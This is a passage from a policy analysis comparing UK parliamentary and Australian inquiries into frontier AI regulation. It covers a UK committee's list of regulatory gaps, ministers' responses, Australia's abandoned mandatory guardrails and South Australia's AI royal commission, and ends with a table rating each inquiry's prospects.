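7. *A power to stop.* No official can restrict or halt the deployment of a dangerous frontier model.
8. *Safeguards for irreversible release.* When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them.
9. *Liability and redress.* People harmed by AI lack an adequate way to hold someone responsible.
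10. *Protection for whistleblowers.* Employees who disclose dangers risk too much by doing so.

Gaps two, three, five and six are about information, and a fairly short statute could fill them. The power to stop is harder because it depends on filling the first gap. A regulator that orders a company to withdraw a model must be able to say, probably in court, what standard the model failed, and there is no agreement on that standard. In the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety*, Rough (2026) notes continuing disagreements about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them.

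The first gap is therefore the most important, and detailed recommendations about it would become outdated fastest. A committee can partly avoid this problem by asking Parliament to name who sets the thresholds and leaving the numbers to whoever is named.

#### The regulator and its reach

The committee wants a regulator that could halt a model's training as well as its release. The power to halt training is more ambitious because it would apply before a company had anything to sell. It would also cover failures like the July attack, which happened during a test.

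However, Britain could enforce this power only against training within its reach. In practice that would mostly mean Google DeepMind's, and even DeepMind could train models in data centres abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic could ignore a British order to stop a training run in the United States unless the regulator could also keep their products out of the British market.

The power over release would work better, since a regulator could ban a company from selling a model in Britain. That would protect British users from some harms but do little about an agent that attacks British computers from abroad.

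Besides a regulator, the MPs proposed targeted laws, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. They also asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. Judging by past replies, one of the likelier outcomes is that ministers will agree to write the strategy but reject every new power in the report.

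#### How ministers have responded so far

The formal reply is due on 18 January 2027. It had not appeared by 7 December, but ministers had already made their position on the main proposals fairly clear.

On 30 November the prime minister appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of the other select committees. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), this would rest on four guardrails:

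- Humans can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands.

The second and third closely match the gaps the committee found in incident reporting and independent verification, but Burnham wants to fill them by international agreement. Business Quarter reported that, when asked about an AI bill, he indicated that common principles should come first. He hopes to get G20 members to agree at their November 2027 summit, though he accepted that governments might have to start sooner. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could include some extra rules in the meantime, but he acknowledged that it does not fully cover AI.

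The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was blunter on 6 December. He rejected a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI and said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He worried mainly that companies might respond by withholding their most advanced models from Britain. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator.

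Reynolds leads the department that Byrne's committee scrutinises, so the written reply is unlikely to contradict him. The government had in effect rejected the report's largest request less than three weeks after it came out.

Britain is a fairly small market, and a company that disliked a British law could end AISI's valuable early access to its models with little loss to itself. But that access is already insecure. By Byrne's account, the United States was delaying British access to some models in July, when Britain had no such law to retaliate against. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

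The risk of driving companies away also depends on what the law requires. Companies still sell their models in the European Union, which requires developers of the most capable ones to assess their risks and report serious incidents, and in California, which now has its own reporting law, SB 53. A similar British reporting duty seems unlikely to drive anyone away. Reynolds's argument is stronger against compulsory testing before release, which would give one government a say over every launch. It is a reasonable objection to that part of the committee's package, but he used it against a law of any kind.

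#### What the committee may have changed

The government has acted on several subjects the committee raised. The November Budget allocated another £500 million to frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Ministers are also strengthening cybersecurity law and have asked companies to be more transparent.

The committee does not deserve credit for most of this. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had probably enabled, gave ministers a more urgent reason to act. The cyber bill was under way long before the report. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government already divided in October over how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. The report may have strengthened one side of that dispute, but nobody outside government can yet tell whether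 it did.

Parliamentary scrutiny had a clearer effect on 30 November, when the prime minister appeared before select committee chairs. The session gave him a deadline for having something to say, and he used it to announce the Cabinet committee. He also asked AISI to publish the letter briefing him on the growing risks, although officials normally keep such advice private. He might have published it anyway, but the session was an obvious occasion to do so.

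The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has said that it will track its recommendations and the commitments that ministers and companies make. It plans further reports, has already asked for evidence on a global convention, and intends to time its work to inform decisions by government, regulators and industry. If it manages that timing, its later reports may matter more than the first, because there will be decisions for them to influence, namely the drafting of rules under the cyber bill and the proposals Britain takes to the G20.

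### Australia's mandatory guardrails

Australia came closer than Britain to a detailed proposal. In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, published ten draft guardrails that would have been compulsory for organisations developing or using AI in high-risk settings. They included testing models before and after deployment, keeping records, ensuring human oversight and giving people a way to challenge decisions. Developers of advanced general-purpose models would also have had to comply. The government asked whether it should amend existing laws, pass a framework law or write a single AI act.

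Two advisory bodies then gave the Australian government opposite advice. In November 2024 a Senate select committee on AI recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses, which would also treat general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, as high-risk. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's standing adviser on economic policy, recommended pausing the proposed mandatory guardrails until ministers had checked whether existing laws were enough. It was concerned that new rules would hold back the economic benefits of AI.

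By then Husic had lost his post. The National AI Plan of December 2025 followed the Productivity Commission's approach of relying on existing laws, and also relied on a new safety institute.

The Productivity Commission may have made a difference by giving ministers a respectable reason to abandon a proposal that their own colleague had published, although sceptics could reasonably point out that ministers picked the adviser who agreed with them. An inquiry can help to stop a law as well as to pass one. A count of implemented recommendations would include the decision to drop the proposal as a success for the Commission.

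### The South Australian royal commission

The next Australian inquiry is in South Australia, a state with fewer than two million people. Its premier, Peter Malinauskas, announced a royal commission into AI on 10 August 2026, warning that the technology posed a "material risk" to the way society operates if left unchecked, according to Xinhua's *South Australia announces major inquiry into AI* (2026). He called the moment an important "fork in the road", according to SBS News' *Australia is getting its first major inquiry into AI* (2026).

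The commissioners started work on 1 October and must report by July 2027. The chair, Iain Ross, is an economist and former Federal Court judge who ran Australia's national workplace tribunal for more than a decade. Kate Pounder was the first chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body. Christopher Manning, a professor of machine learning at Stanford University, directed its AI laboratory until 2025. The state expects to spend up to A$3 million, according to Information Age's *South Australia names AI Royal Commission panel* (2026).

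The choice of Ross reflects the terms of reference, which are mostly about the economy. The commissioners will examine productivity, jobs, education, public services and how AI could simplify the state's regulations. They must also consider safety and AI's effects on trust and democracy, and recommend practical steps for the short to medium term, according to The Queenslander's *Former judge selected as nation-first AI probe boots up* (2026). This remit suits a state government, but it leaves little time to examine whether a company can keep control of its most capable models.

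The government has tried to address two common objections to inquiries, that they hold up policy and that they take too long. It said that no state regulation or policy on AI would have to wait for the commission. Nine months is quick for a royal commission, though long enough for the leading models to change a good deal.

Independence is a harder problem. South Australia recently signed an agreement with OpenAI to develop AI skills, support local research and attract investment. Pounder has worked with OpenAI, and Manning is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI. These ties don't suggest that they will be unfair, and a commission without such people would understand less. But if the commissioners go easy on the industry, critics could easily blame those ties. Some businesses worry instead that excessive rules could send investment offshore, as Mitchell (2026) reported in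 *South Australia launches AI royal commission amid caution*.

#### What a state can do about foreign companies

The commission cannot compel OpenAI or Anthropic to produce records held in California, and a state government that wants investment from these companies has reason not to push them hard.

South Australia's power to act on the report is similarly limited. The state could set conditions for AI in its schools, hospitals and public service, and refuse to buy systems whose developers will not disclose test results. It could also pass broader laws, but the Australian constitution gives the national Parliament explicit power over foreign corporations, and national law prevails over conflicting state law. A licensing regime for frontier models would realistically have to come from the national government.

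Malinauskas has got round this limit before. In 2024 he asked Robert French, a former chief justice of Australia, to work out how a state could keep children off social media. French's report, published that September, included a draft bill. Within days the prime minister promised national legislation, and in November Parliament set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. The law took effect in December 2025 and applies to American and Chinese platforms.

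French deserves some of the credit, since a draft bill made a ban look workable. But the opposition had already promised one, a newspaper campaign was demanding it, and the policy was popular. The case suggests that a state inquiry can speed up a national decision that both main parties are inclined to make. Frontier AI regulation does not yet have that kind of support in Canberra, where the government dropped its own guardrails a year ago.

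#### The nuclear precedent

A well-run inquiry can also fail, as one did in South Australia. In March 2015 the premier, Jay Weatherill, set up a royal commission under Kevin Scarce, a former naval officer and state governor, to consider whether the state should do more with nuclear energy. In his May 2016 report, Scarce mainly proposed that South Australia store and dispose of other countries' used nuclear fuel. He estimated that the business could earn the state more than A$100 billion over its life, after costs.

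Scarce said the plan would need public consent and support from both main parties. Weatherill then asked a citizens' jury of more than 300 randomly selected people to consider the proposal over several weekends. In November 2016, two-thirds of the jurors opposed it under any circumstances. They doubted the economic case and did not trust the government to manage it, and many were unwilling to overrule Aboriginal communities who opposed it. The Liberal opposition withdrew its support within days, and Weatherill gave up the idea the following year.

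The commission had good evidence, a sympathetic premier and a quick timetable, but its main proposal failed. The public had not asked for a waste dump, and people were not persuaded to want one by an expert report. The jurors also considered the plan only after Scarce had finished, when they could accept or reject it but had little chance to change it.

The AI commission will hold community forums and surveys while it is still working, which is an improvement. It is also less likely to face such a straightforward refusal, because most of its proposals will probably be about skills and public services. Its terms exclude data centres, which are the part of the AI industry most like a nuclear waste site because they have a fixed location and neighbours who may object. Excluding them makes the inquiry easier to manage, but it means the commissioners won't address a decision that South Australians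 might most want to be consulted on.

### How the current inquiries compare

The table shows how the three current inquiries rated in early December 2026 on six conditions that helped earlier inquiries. Each rating reflects the inquiry's chance of affecting frontier AI in particular. "Sponsor" means someone in power who wants to act on the report, and "bill" means a bill that could include its proposals.

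| Test | UK business committee | UK human rights committee | South Australian royal commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | Partial: the Hugging Face and Department for Work and Pensions attacks, neither with mass casualties | Weak: many separate harms and no single event | Weak: general concern about jobs and society |
| Access | Partial: companies attend voluntarily and AISI can help, but MPs have no practical way to force disclosure | Weak: voluntary evidence, mostly about how organisations use AI | Partial: legal powers in the state, none over records in the United States |
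| Speed | Strong: first report five weeks after the hearing, with more to follow | Weak: 14 months from launch to report | Partial: nine months |
| Sponsor | Weak: the business secretary opposes a new law and the prime minister wants an international agreement first | Weak: ministers defended existing regulators | Strong in Adelaide, where the premier started it; none yet in Canberra |
| Bill | Partial: the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could carry rules on access and reporting, but probably not a regulator | Weak: ministers have no AI bill planned | Weak: no state or national bill on frontier models |
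| Follow-up | Strong: the committee has promised to track its recommendations | Partial: a standing committee that may return to the subject | Weak: it ends when it reports, with no monitor arranged |
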